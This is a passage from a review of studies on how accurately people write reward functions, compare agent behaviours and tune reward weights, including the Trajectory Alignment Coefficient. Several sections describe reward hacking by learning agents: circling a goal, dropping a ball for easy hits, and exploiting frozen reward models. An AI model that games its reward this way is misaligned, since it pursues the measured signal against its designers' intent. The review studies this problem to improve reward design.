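Picking one of three videos is much easier than filling in a grid, and guessing would get a third of the answers right. The task also used only correct specifications. To check their own work, people would need to notice when a reward function favours something they did not intend, possibly something that none of the three videos shows. High accuracy on this task is encouraging for tools that let people see what a specification leads to, but it doesn't show that people can find faults in a specification by reading it.

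### A larger study of household robots

In a larger, independent experiment, Ayalew, Wang and colleagues found the same typical mistake (*Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). They had 409 people program a simulated household robot, for example to deliver coffee to somebody who could be in any room. Two-thirds had no programming experience. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four interfaces and three of ten tasks. They counted a program as correct only if it worked in every test run, with random starting conditions where the task had them.

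| What the user specifies | Correct programs | Mean minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A sequence of actions | 72% | 4.8 |
| If-then rules | 68% | 4.3 |
| Goals only | 60% | 5.3 |
| Goals, possible actions and relevant facts | 51% | 5.3 |

The differences in time were not statistically significant. Among the people who got goal-only programs wrong, 17 (34%) had listed a goal for every step instead of the result they wanted. This closely matches what Rani and colleagues saw, and the ranking of the interfaces also fits their explanation. If people naturally think of a task as a procedure, they should do best when they can write one down. For tasks with many possible arrangements, such as finding a toy that could be in any room, people did better with goals than with if-then rules, because listing every case is tedious and easy to get wrong.

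This study provides less evidence about numerical rewards. Ayalew and colleagues worried that users would struggle to choose numbers, so they let people mark each goal as high, medium or low priority and converted these labels to rewards of 5, 3 and 1. They also excluded 53 people who had submitted empty programs, which may make all four interfaces look easier than they were. Even so, 60% is a more realistic estimate of how often novices state a workable goal than 18% or 73%, because it comes from a much larger sample and more varied tasks. Four in ten goal-only programs failed even though participants could watch a simulation of the robot before submitting.

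### Why experts can fail where novices succeed

The same share of experts, 47%, wrote reward functions that were valid when food and water were at opposite corners in the study by Booth and colleagues. This doesn't show that novices are as good as experts, because a novice's reward function only had to reproduce one trajectory from a known starting point in a world without chance, while an expert's had to work over a long episode with random events and in different layouts.

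The most important difference is whether the same points can be collected repeatedly. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that robots in their tasks could not get stuck in loops, so a robot could not keep returning to points that a participant had placed midway. The agent in the food-and-water task could collect such points on every step by staying at the water.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a robot earns 10 points for picking up a suitcase and 50 for ending the task after delivering it, with a discount factor of 0.99. If it picks up the suitcase, carries it, puts it down and ends the task, its return is

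10 + 0.99³ × 50 ≈ 59.

Now suppose that the robot can put the suitcase down and pick it up again as often as it likes. If it does this forever, it earns 10 points on every second step:

10 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 503.

Numbers that are correct in the first world are useless in the second. Real learning agents find such loops. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) recounts a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal. The agent learned to circle the goal, collecting reward without arriving.

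The novices may therefore have succeeded with midway points more because of the tasks than because of their skill. Neither study gave novices and experts the same problem, so the effect of AI training on accuracy remains unknown. A simple test would give both groups a version of the suitcase task in which the robot can earn the midway points repeatedly.

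## How accurately do people judge which of two behaviours is better?

Comparing two behaviours is easier than writing a goal or a reward function, because a person only has to pick the better one. Researchers test how accurately people do this by teaching them a reward function, showing them pairs of behaviours, and checking their choices against that function.

People may choose against the taught reward because they overlooked something or pressed the wrong key, because they misunderstood how the environment works, or because they wanted something other than what the reward function measures. Random slips tend to cancel out over many answers, but a shared misunderstanding or a different goal pushes the answers in one direction, so collecting more of them only leads a program to assign a higher probability to the wrong reward.

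### A delivery task with known rewards

For a study of preference models, Knox and colleagues taught people to steer a delivery van through a town laid out on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and either event ended the trip. Each move cost 1 dollar on plain road and 2 on brick. A roadblock cost 1 more, and a coin gave back 1. Participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, first drove the van in practice towns. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips and answered "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers designed the task so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route.

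Of the 143 participants, 58 scored below 4.5 out of 7 on a test of the rules. Of the 85 who passed, 35 (41%) at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The researchers removed both groups, which left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons. The experiments cost $2,145, or about $1.18 for each remaining comparison.

A single choice of the clip with a collision was enough for removal, so the 41% doesn't mean that people usually misjudge collisions. Someone who errs on 5% of comparisons and sees ten pairs in which only one clip hits a sheep would have a 40% chance of making at least one mistake (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Many of the 35 may therefore have understood the task and slipped once. Removing them makes the remaining answers look more accurate than those of everyone who signed up.

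### Total reward or regret

Even with a known reward function, it isn't obvious what makes one clip better than another. Suppose the van starts on plain road, ten moves from its destination. In clip A it drives three moves closer, and in clip B three moves further away. Both clips cost 3 dollars, so a model that adds up the rewards within each clip predicts that people will choose at random, but almost anybody would pick A.

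Knox and colleagues call the sum of the rewards within a clip its partial return, because it leaves out everything that happens afterwards. Their alternative, regret, takes the future into account. Let V be the highest expected return that the van can still get from a given position. When every action has a predictable result,

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end)).

From ten moves away, the van pays for nine moves and earns 50 on arrival, so V is 41. Clip A ends where V is 44, and clip B ends where V is 38:

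regret of A = 41 − (−3 + 44) = 0

regret of B = 41 − (−3 + 38) = 6

The two models turn these quantities into probabilities in the same way:

partial return: P(A preferred to B) = logistic(partial return of A − partial return of B)

regret: P(A preferred to B) = logistic(regret of B − regret of A)

Here logistic(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), a shorter form of the Bradley-Terry formula. The partial-return model gives A a probability of 50%, and the regret model gives it 99.8%. When outcomes are random, the general version of regret adds up the expected return that each action loses. A sensible decision therefore has zero regret even if it turns out badly, and buying a lottery ticket has some regret even if the ticket wins.

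Any figure for human accuracy depends on which model of preference defines the better behaviour. If one clip has the higher partial return and the other has the lower regret, somebody who picks the second clip is right only under the regret model.

To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues calculated both quantities from the true reward function and used them to predict the 1,812 choices. The table gives the average penalty, on the same logarithmic scale as before, for choices not used to fit the model. The last column, which is not in the paper, converts the penalty back into a typical probability.

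| Model | Average penalty | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Separate weights for V(start), partial return and V(end) | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicts people's choices better than partial return, but neither predicts them well. Scoring well was hard because the researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which the models disagree, and because no model can get a penalty below 0.693 on an answer of "same". But the participants had learned the rewards and passed a test, so the low probabilities suggest that people's judgments depend on more than either formula includes.

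The weights in the last model suggest that people noticed where the van ended up but made too little allowance for how good or bad its starting position was. They gave the end of a clip nearly as much weight as the regret formula does, but gave the start only about half as much as the formula does. Adding a constant chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, didn't improve any of the predictions.

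Knox and colleagues also split the comparisons at random into training sets of various sizes, learned a reward function from each, and computed the best policy for it. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With roughly 18 to 90, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, so its main advantage here was that it needed fewer answers from people. But it needs more computing, because the program must re-estimate V for each reward function it tries. This is manageable on a small grid but much harder for a complex robot.

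### Why correct comparisons can still give a wrong reward

The partial-return model did well in that test only because the researchers had collected extra data to help it. When they used only the 1,437 comparisons from the first round, reward functions learned with the partial-return model always led to driving that was worse than random, while those learned with the regret model always led to near-optimal driving.

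The cause was the kind of question, not the quality of the answers. Both clips in a pair always had the same number of moves before the trip ended, so adding a constant to the reward for each move changes both partial returns equally. For example, two clips of three moves on plain road each have a partial return of −3 if a move costs 1 dollar, and 3 if a learned reward function instead pays 1 dollar a move. The difference between the clips is zero either way, so people's answers fit both reward functions equally well. But an agent that earns money for every move will drive around forever and avoid the destination.

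Inconsistent choices can't help here, as they could in the earlier example of a crash worth −50 or −90, because a constant cancels out of the formula however noisy the choices are. More answers to the same kind of question won't help either. The researchers solved the problem by adding more than 300 comparisons, including a new kind in which one trip ended sooner than the other.

Regret doesn't have this weakness, because rewarding the van for each move changes which route is best, and therefore which clip has the lower regret. Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose by regret, unlimited comparisons always lead to a reward function with the right optimal policies. However, the table shows that real people choose by regret only loosely.

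### How noisy are people's choices?

Researchers often allow for slips by adding a number to the choice formula, the rationality coefficient β (beta):

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β × R(A)) / (exp(β × R(A)) + exp(β × R(B)))

Suppose A has a return of 10 and B has a return of 8. At β = 1, the model is the Bradley-Terry formula, and a person picks A 88% of the time. At β = 0.1, the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)), or 55%, barely better than chance. At β = 0, the choice is completely random, and at β = 10, mistakes practically never happen.

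The value of β can be interpreted only if the scale of the rewards is known. Multiplying every reward by ten and dividing β by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a β of 0.1 in one study may describe more careful people than a β of 1 in another.

Many researchers set β to 1 or another fixed value for everybody. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this does harm and found that overestimating people's rationality can be very damaging.

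Suppose a program is choosing between two reward functions. The first gives behaviour A a reward of 10 and behaviour B a reward of 8, and the second swaps these values. The first is correct, but the person picks B by mistake. If the program assumes β = 1, that single answer multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong reward function by 0.88 / 0.12, or about 7.4. If it assumes β = 0.1, the answer multiplies them by only 1.2. A person whose true β is 0.1 will make this mistake 45% of the time, so a program that assumes β = 1 can quickly become confident in the wrong reward function.

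Ghosal and colleagues simulated people giving feedback on routes through a grid. The feedback was noisier when β was lower. One program estimated β in advance from 20 answers to questions about known rewards. When the simulated people were very noisy, this program did much better than one that assumed β = 1, and about as well as one that knew the true value. Setting β too low did less harm than setting it too high, so Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side.

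They also offer a proof that a low β does no harm when the person never makes a mistake, but the proof leaves out the denominator of the formula. With β = 1, a true difference of 2 between the options gives the correct choice a probability of 88%. A false reward function with a difference of 5 gives it 99%, so the false one fits error-free answers better. The simulations therefore support the advice more strongly than the proof does. Following the advice also means that more answers are needed. In the example above, it takes ten correct answers at β = 0.1 to provide as much evidence as one at β = 1.

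People's errors aren't always random, so the researchers also simulated people with consistent biases. Estimating β helped when the simulated people cared too much about immediate rewards or about the most intense moment of an experience, but not when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen next.

The same paper includes a user study of only seven people. Each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five known reward functions. To give a demonstration, a person steered the agent through the task, which the researchers made difficult with slippery controls. The researchers estimated β from four of the reward functions and tried to recover the fifth. Participants answered the comparisons nearly perfectly, so estimating β made little difference there, but it did help with demonstrations. It helped most when the program could choose which type of feedback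 to request.

This result suggests that people can compare behaviours very accurately when the task is simple. It isn't a general accuracy rate, because it comes from 175 comparisons that the researchers designed to be easy. Estimating β also takes extra human time, and it works only if people can judge behaviours by a reward function that someone else has given them.

Accuracy also affects which kind of feedback is worth collecting. In the simulations, a demonstration provided more information than a comparison when people were highly rational, but less when they were very noisy. Ghosal and colleagues did not count the time or mental effort each type takes, which they leave to future work.

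### Mistaken beliefs about the environment

Someone who knows exactly what they want can still give misleading feedback if they are wrong about what will happen. Shaheen, West and Zhang tested this in a randomised experiment with 211 people, nearly all from Arizona State University (*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*).

Participants helped an elf plan a route across a grid to reach a cookie without falling into holes. Some, chosen at random, read that the ground was stable and the edges were safe, while the others read that the ground was extremely slippery and sloped towards the holes. Everyone then rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route along the edge. They gave feedback in three games, in which they picked the better of two routes, dragged parts of a route to correct it, or placed obstacles to force the elf onto another route. They never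 saw the elf travel, so they couldn't check their beliefs against the outcome.

The rewards that the researchers used to compute ideal routes show how much such a belief matters. Each step costs 1, the cookie is worth 10, and a fall costs 100. On slippery ground, the elf has a one-in-three chance of slipping on a tile next to a hole. Imagine a short route of 11 steps that passes one such tile, and a safe route of 15 steps. On stable ground, ignoring discounting, the short route has a return of −1 and the long one −5. On slippery ground, if a slip would come after about five steps, the expected return of the short route is

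2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × (−105) ≈ −36.

The same reward function favours the short route for somebody who trusts the ground and the long route for somebody who doesn't. If the ground is stable, a program built on the assumption that everybody knows this will wrongly infer that the cautious person prefers longer routes.

People whose instructions said the ground was stable thought a slip was less likely, and their feedback favoured routes closer to the holes. The instructions shifted feedback by about one standard deviation in total (the sum of effects that the paper reports separately). Shaheen and colleagues attribute 0.59 of this to changed beliefs about slipping when the pictures showed grass (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.92), and 0.33 when they showed ice (0.15 to 0.55).

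The rest of the shift must have another explanation. Perhaps some participants answered as they thought the text implied they should, although the researchers tried to prevent this by describing the ground without recommending a route. The share of the shift that came from beliefs is also less certain than its total size, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random but could not assign the beliefs.

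The effect didn't differ significantly between the three games, so switching from comparisons to corrections probably won't solve the problem. Lowering β won't solve it either, because that treats the answers as noisier versions of the truth, when people are consistently answering a different question. Deliberate training or better wording might help, since instructions can evidently change people's judgments.

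Real misconceptions are usually subtler than the one in this experiment, confusing solid ground with ice. The researchers measured how the feedback changed but did not train an agent on it, so the results don't show how much worse an agent would behave.

### People who want something else

The third kind of error appears in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, in which Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play video games without access to the score. The agents learned from an expert's recorded play and from comparisons of 1.7-second clips. Some comparisons came from contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. The researchers told these contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. A full set of 6,800 comparisons takes about nine hours at the paper's rate of 750 an hour.

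In other runs, a program made the comparisons according to the game's score. Agents trained on human answers did about as well as those trained on the program's answers in most games, clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and better only in Beamrider.

To test whether mistakes could explain this, the researchers made the program give wrong answers at various rates. They estimated that the contractors made mistakes 5% to 10% of the time. Errors at that rate had little effect on performance in most games but seriously harmed it in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and few comparisons are informative.

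Slips therefore do not explain the poor results in Breakout and Pong. In those games, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the reward model sometimes rewarded dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they also marked down clips in which the character died, although dying doesn't reduce the score, and the agent became passive.

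It seems wrong to call all of these answers mistakes, since someone who dislikes seeing the character die has a reasonable preference that differs from the game's scoring rule. If the researchers counted every disagreement with the score as a mistake, the 5% to 10% includes these differences in preference as well as slips. The comparison is also rough because each human condition had only one training run, and training results vary a lot by chance.

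The Atari results also show that the share of correct comparisons can reveal little about a reward model. In the racing game Enduro, the reward model failed to predict many comparisons between clips with nearly equal scores, but the agent still learned to play well because the model recognised the most important events, such as crashes.

But when the researchers took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new agents from scratch, the results were poor in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The new agents found behaviour to which the models gave very high reward but which scored badly in the game. The reward models probably came from runs judged by the program, so human error was not the likely cause. The researchers used the best of several runs for each game, and only the program had judged more than one run per game.

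Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation of this kind only when they stopped collecting comparisons. A judge who keeps comparing new clips during training can mark down bad behaviour soon after it appears, but someone then has to keep making comparisons for as long as the agent is learning.

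## Does a score of agreement with an expert's ranking help people choose and tune rewards?

Comparisons can also help a practitioner who writes the reward function by hand. *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment* (Muslimani, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which scores how well a candidate reward function's ordering of trajectories matches an expert's ranking. The paper used this score to measure how far human-designed reward functions depart from a stakeholder's preferences.

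Two later user studies, each with 11 practitioners, tested whether seeing the score helps people. Participants chose between finished reward functions in one study and set the reward weights in the other. In both, people who saw the score did better and reported less effort. However, Muslimani led both studies and the paper that proposed the score, and nobody appears to have repeated the studies independently.

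### How the coefficient works

The coefficient is Kendall's tau-b, a version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the expert and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the expert's ranking.

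In the driving example, the reward function orders five of the six pairs as a cautious person would and reverses the sixth, the parked car and the gamble:

(5 − 1) / √(6 × 6) = 4/6 ≈ 0.67

When there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + score) / 2, so a score of 0.67 means that the two rankings agree on the order of 83% of pairs.

Changing the return of a crash from −50 to −90 gives the gamble and the parked car the same return. The score rises to 5 / √(6 × 5), or 0.91. At −100, all six pairs agree and the score is 1.

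Without the gamble, only three pairs would remain, and the original reward function would get a perfect score despite its fault. The coefficient can handle gambles like this one, but in both user studies the expert's preferences covered only recorded runs. Neither study therefore tested whether a reward function leads to acceptable risks.

In their 2025 paper, Muslimani and colleagues prove that two common changes to a reward function don't affect the score. One is to multiply every reward by a positive number a and add a constant b. If a trajectory never ends, its return G becomes

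a × G + b / (1 − γ).

All the returns change in the same way, so their order stays the same. The order can change if some runs end sooner than others, because the constant then adds more to the longer runs. That was the problem with the delivery van, which could earn more reward by driving around forever than by arriving.

The other change is potential-based shaping, a form of reward shaping that does not alter which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), such as a higher number for places nearer the destination. The new reward for moving from s to s′ is

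r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

When these rewards add up over an endless trajectory, every potential cancels except the one at the start, so the new return is G − Φ(start). This matters because designers often shape rewards, and if harmless shaping changed the score, a practitioner could not tell that change from one caused by a real fault.

The guarantee holds only if the trajectories share a starting state or have the same probabilities of starting in each state. Suppose the potential is minus the number of blocks to the destination. One drive starts 2 blocks away and has a return of 8, and another starts 8 blocks away and has a return of 5. Shaping changes their returns to 8 + 2 = 10 and 5 + 8 = 13, which reverses their order.

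Cutting a run short also leaves part of the last state's potential in the total, about 13% after 200 steps with a discount factor of 0.99.

### How many trajectories does an expert need to rank?

A score from a short ranking takes less effort to get but is less reliable. Muslimani and colleagues measured how much less reliable it is, using the food-and-water task from the study of experts' reward functions. They scored 54 reward functions, most of them written by participants in that earlier study, against a ranking of 1,200 trajectories. They then scored the same functions against much smaller samples and used Kendall's tau to compare how the small and large rankings ordered the 54 functions. They repeated this 50 times for each sample size.

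The second and third columns of the table are not in the paper. The third assumes the expert sorts the trajectories by an efficient method, comparing two at a time.

| Trajectories ranked | Pairs | Comparisons needed to sort them | Mean correlation with the full set | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | about 22 | 0.795 | 0.131 |
| 12 | 66 | about 30 | 0.828 | 0.105 |
| 25 | 300 | about 86 | 0.930 | 0.036 |
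| 100 | 4,950 | about 530 | 0.979 | 0.009 |
| 500 | 124,750 | about 3,800 | 0.992 | 0.005 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.83 means that scores based on 12 trajectories and on 1,200 give the same answer about which of two reward functions is better about 91 times in 100. With 25 trajectories instead of 12, this rises to about 96. Going from 12 to 25 nearly triples the sorting work but makes an unlucky sample much less likely, since the standard deviation falls by two-thirds. Using more than 100 trajectories adds almost no benefit.

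These figures are optimistic for a human expert. The researchers computed the rankings from the task's true score, so the table includes the error from using few trajectories but not the error from ranking them wrongly. The samples were also deliberately varied, with equal numbers of poor, middling and good runs from partly trained agents. In a real project, most of the reward functions might differ in subtler ways, and the trajectories might all look alike. The results come from the paper's supplementary material, which peer reviewers may not have checked.

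The researchers used the same starting position and layout for every trajectory, with food and water at adjacent corners, to satisfy the condition on starting states. But in the earlier study, many experts' reward functions worked when food and water were at adjacent corners and failed when they were at opposite corners. A ranking of trajectories from only the easy layout may not reveal that fault, however many trajectories it includes.

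### Choosing between two reward functions

In the 2025 user study, 11 practitioners who had all done research on reinforcement learning had to choose reward functions on behalf of a domain expert. They read about the food-and-water task and took a quiz, and most also played the game. They then watched clips of 12 trajectories that the expert had supposedly ranked.

Each participant made 12 choices between two reward functions, four in each of three conditions. In every condition, they could go back to the expert's ranking and the clips. In the control condition, they otherwise saw only the functions, which were four numbers each. In another condition, they also saw each function's coefficient. In the third, they saw the coefficient and a plot with lines connecting each trajectory's place in the expert's ranking to its place in the reward function's ranking. A choice was correct if agents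 trained on the chosen function did better on the task than agents trained on the other one.

| Information shown | Correct choices | Mean time | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 661 seconds | 3.19 |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 334 seconds | 1.96 |
| With the coefficient and plot | 95% | 393 seconds | 1.83 |

The improvement in correct choices was statistically significant for both the coefficient alone (p = 0.01) and the coefficient with the plot (p = 0.006). The shares correspond to roughly 29, 41 and 42 correct choices out of 44. The paper's abstract reports a 41% increase, which is the relative increase from 29 to 41, or about 27 percentage points. Without the coefficient, six of the 11 participants did no better than chance.

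The paper gives no unit, but sessions lasted about 90 minutes, so the times must be in seconds. They probably cover all four choices in a condition, which would be 11 minutes without help and about 6 with it. The difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.04 and 0.07 before correction). With so few people, one or two slow participants can change the average a lot.

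The averages also obscure two very different groups of participants. Six took longer without the coefficient and plot than with them, and still made worse choices. Three others chose correctly every time without this help and were slower with it, because it only gave them more to read.

Workload scores fell significantly in both conditions with the coefficient, by 1.2 to 1.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7. The paper describes this as a 1.5-fold reduction, but such ratios mean little on a scale that starts at 1. If the same answers were scored from 0 to 6, the reduction with the coefficient alone would be 2.3-fold.

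Eight of the 11 participants liked the combination of coefficient and plot best. Two liked the coefficient alone least, because a single number did not show them where a reward function went wrong. The plot did not noticeably improve participants' choices, but their accuracy was already so high that it could not have improved much.

### Why the choices were easier than they look

The supplementary material lists all 12 pairs of reward functions, and they make the task look much simpler. In 11 of the pairs, one function was almost useless. Agents trained on it spent only one to two steps of a 200-step episode without hunger, compared with 30 to 52 for agents trained on the other function. All 11 of these functions give a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, the same fault as in P25's.

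Choosing the function with the lower reward for being hungry but not thirsty gives the correct answer in all 12 pairs. Perhaps the three people who needed no help had noticed this. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps people detect one severe and common error. It provides little evidence about whether the coefficient helps them choose between two reasonable reward functions, because only one of the 12 pairs was close.

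The coefficient also had an unusual advantage because the researchers computed the "expert" ranking from the number of steps without hunger, the same measure they used to decide which choices were correct. Participants who saw the coefficient were in effect seeing a summary of the answer key. The study therefore measures how much the coefficient can help when the expert's ranking contains no mistakes and takes no one's time to produce.

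### Setting eight weights from scratch

Real designers seldom choose from a list of finished reward functions. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, therefore asked practitioners to set the weights themselves. The task was Lunar Lander, in which an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it between two flags. Its reward is a weighted sum of eight features:

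- change in distance to the landing pad
- change in speed
- change in tilt
- change in the number of legs touching the ground
- use of the side engines
- use of the main engine
- crashing
- landing safely

This time, one of the researchers provided the preferences by watching 148 pairs of clips, without seeing any scores, and choosing the better clip in each. Participants saw 15 of these pairs, picked at random. They could adjust the weights as often as they liked and see the return of each clip under their current weights. The researchers randomly assigned six of the 11 participants to see the coefficient as well.

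The control group could therefore have checked any of the 15 pairs by hand. For those pairs, the coefficient added only the counting, so the size of its apparent effect is surprising. Agents trained on reward functions from the group with the coefficient landed on the pad in 63% of test episodes on average, compared with 20% for the control group. Mean workload was about 30% lower with the coefficient (2.81 versus 4.07).

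The table lists every participant's final reward function, sorted from the highest coefficient to the lowest. Each landing rate covers 125 episodes from five training runs.

| Saw the coefficient? | Final coefficient | Landed on the pad | Adjustments to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |
| Yes | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| Yes | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
| Yes | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
| No | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
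| No | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
| Yes | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| No | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| Yes | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| No | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| No | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |

The control group's average of 20% comes entirely from one person, whose agents landed almost every time. Agents trained on the reward functions of the group's other four members never landed on the pad. In the second group, four of six people had agents that landed at least 60% of the time.

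The evidence for this difference is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports p-values of 0.042 for landings and 0.018 for workload. Recalculating them from the published data shows that both come from one-sided tests, which check for a difference only in the expected direction. Two-sided tests give about 0.08 and 0.04. The group with the coefficient also rated its experience in reward design slightly higher (5.8 versus 5.0 out of 7). That difference was not significant, but random assignment doesn't reliably balance groups this small.

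The coefficient did not save much work. People who saw it adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with about 50 times for those who did not. The number of adjustments varied widely within each group, from 5 to 89 with the coefficient and from 8 to 86 without it. The paper does not report how long the tuning or the 148 comparisons took, so we don't know whether the coefficient made each adjustment quicker.

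### What a high or low score means

A low coefficient was a reliable warning in this study. None of the three reward functions that scored below 0.5 produced a landing on the pad, and each contained an obvious mistake. Two participants gave the distance feature a positive weight, which rewarded the lander for being farther away, and the third rewarded crashing. One of the three could see their score of 0.42 and submitted the weights anyway.

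Above 0.6, the coefficient is a much weaker guide to how often agents land. Landing rates for the eight reward functions in that range went from 0% to 100%, and the one that scored 0.62 did better than those that scored 0.73 and 0.75. Lunar Lander's standard reward function also scores only 0.62 on the 148 comparisons, yet agents trained on it landed on the pad every time.

One reason is that some of the expert's preferences had little to do with landing. When both clips showed failures, the expert preferred a quick crash to one that wasted fuel by hovering first. Reversing such a pair lowers a reward function's agreement score as much as ranking a crash above a landing.

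The coefficient can also fail to predict an agent's performance because of how the agent learns. The person with a score of 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. This describes the main goal well, but it gives an agent no guidance until the agent happens to land, and this person's agent landed only 17% of the time. The coefficient measures how well a reward function ranks finished behaviour, not how easily an algorithm can learn from it. The researchers trained all the agents with one algorithm, so some of the functions whose agents never landed might have worked with another.

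The treatment of ties can also make a score look better than it is. Under this reward function, any two clips without a safe landing have the same return. If it ordered no pairs wrongly, and the expert called no pairs equal, a score of 0.73 means that it left about 69 of the 148 pairs tied:

79 / √(148 × 79) ≈ 0.73

A reward function without ties would need to order about 128 pairs correctly to get the same score.

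Wang, Ou and colleagues tested the coefficient independently in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*. They took the true reward functions for two tasks, finding a key to open a door and making a simulated robot run. They made worse versions by adding a bonus for an unrelated goal, such as visiting a certain square. The coefficient was 1.0 for the true reward, for a version with a small bonus and for a version with a bonus large enough to divert the agent. Only reward functions with no useful information scored lower, at −1.0.

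This result is partly due to the choice of trajectories. Every pair compared a run by a fully trained agent with one by a half-trained agent, and neither agent had a reason to pursue the unrelated goal. A faulty reward function could therefore still order all the pairs correctly, as in the driving example without the gamble. Including runs that visited the extra square might have lowered the score.

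Wang and colleagues propose a different solution, a program that learns from the preferred runs and generates a series of policies, each better than the last. It then checks whether the reward function ranks the whole series correctly. On the door task, the true reward scored 0.98, the reward with the small bonus scored 0.64 and the one with the large bonus scored 0.48. The method needs no additional comparisons from people, but it assumes that the preferred runs come from a nearly optimal expert. The program also has to run each policy in the environment, and it can go wrong when there are few comparisons.

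### Learning the weights from the same comparisons

Since people needed more than 40 adjustments even with help, Muslimani and colleagues looked for a way to let a program set the weights. Ideally, the program would try to raise the coefficient directly. But learning algorithms work by making many small improvements, and a small change in a weight usually doesn't reverse any pair, so the coefficient stays the same. Their method, Soft-TAC, replaces the sudden jump from "wrong" to "right" with a smooth curve:

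Soft-TAC = average of y × tanh(α × (G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories in a pair, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α controls its steepness. As α grows, Soft-TAC approaches the coefficient if there are no ties. The program minimises 1 − Soft-TAC.

The usual alternative is the logarithmic penalty from the Bradley-Terry model, called cross-entropy. The table compares the two at α = 1, the value used in the experiments. The first column is the preferred trajectory's return minus the other's.

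| Difference in return | Soft-TAC penalty | Cross-entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct order) | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| −2 (wrong order) | 1.96 | 2.13 |
| −10 (wrong order) | 2.00 | 10.00 |

With Soft-TAC, the penalty for a single pair is never more than 2. When the reward strongly disagrees with the person's ranking of a pair, small changes to the weights barely change the penalty, so that pair has almost no influence on the weights. With cross-entropy, the same pair continues to influence them. Soft-TAC's behavior is useful if the person made a mistake, but harmful if the person was right and the pair shows a rare but important case, because the program can't distinguish the two.

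The paper proves that Soft-TAC finds the same best reward function whether or not some answers are wrong, as long as each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. But the proof assumes that α approaches infinity, where the curve becomes a sudden jump again and the program can no longer make small improvements. So the proof doesn't strictly apply to the experiments.

The researchers compared the two penalties on four tasks. The last column shows agents trained on the reward function that comes with each task.

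| Task and measure | Source of the comparisons | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Standard reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 148 by one researcher | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher, final return | ratings by 7 people | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, final return | ratings by 6 people | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time | 1,429 from recorded lap times | 270.7 s | 277.7 s | 276.0 s |

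Higher numbers are better except for lap time. Soft-TAC was ahead in all four tasks, but only the difference in lap time was statistically significant. The comparison with cross-entropy also somewhat favors Soft-TAC, because the version of cross-entropy in these experiments has no limit on the penalty for a pair. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, which limits that penalty to about 3.

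For Lunar Lander, the learned weights did about as well as those of the practitioners who saw the coefficient (70% and 63%) and significantly better than the control group's. A program can therefore replace the manual adjustments, although it still needs the expert's 148 comparisons and someone to choose the features.

Raising the coefficient did not reliably improve the agent, though. The ten reward functions that Soft-TAC learned for Lunar Lander have coefficients between 0.81 and 0.88, far above the standard reward function's 0.62, but their agents landed less often. The learned functions matched the expert's choices more closely, including choices between two failures, but this did not make them better for training an agent to land.

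In tasks with two simulated robots, Reacher and Hopper, people rated one clip at a time instead of comparing pairs. The researchers turned any two unequal ratings into a comparison. For Reacher, about 159 ratings per person produced nearly 10,000 pairs. These pairs contain much less information than 10,000 separate judgments, because one careless rating affects every pair that includes the clip. The agents also performed far worse than agents trained with the standard reward functions.

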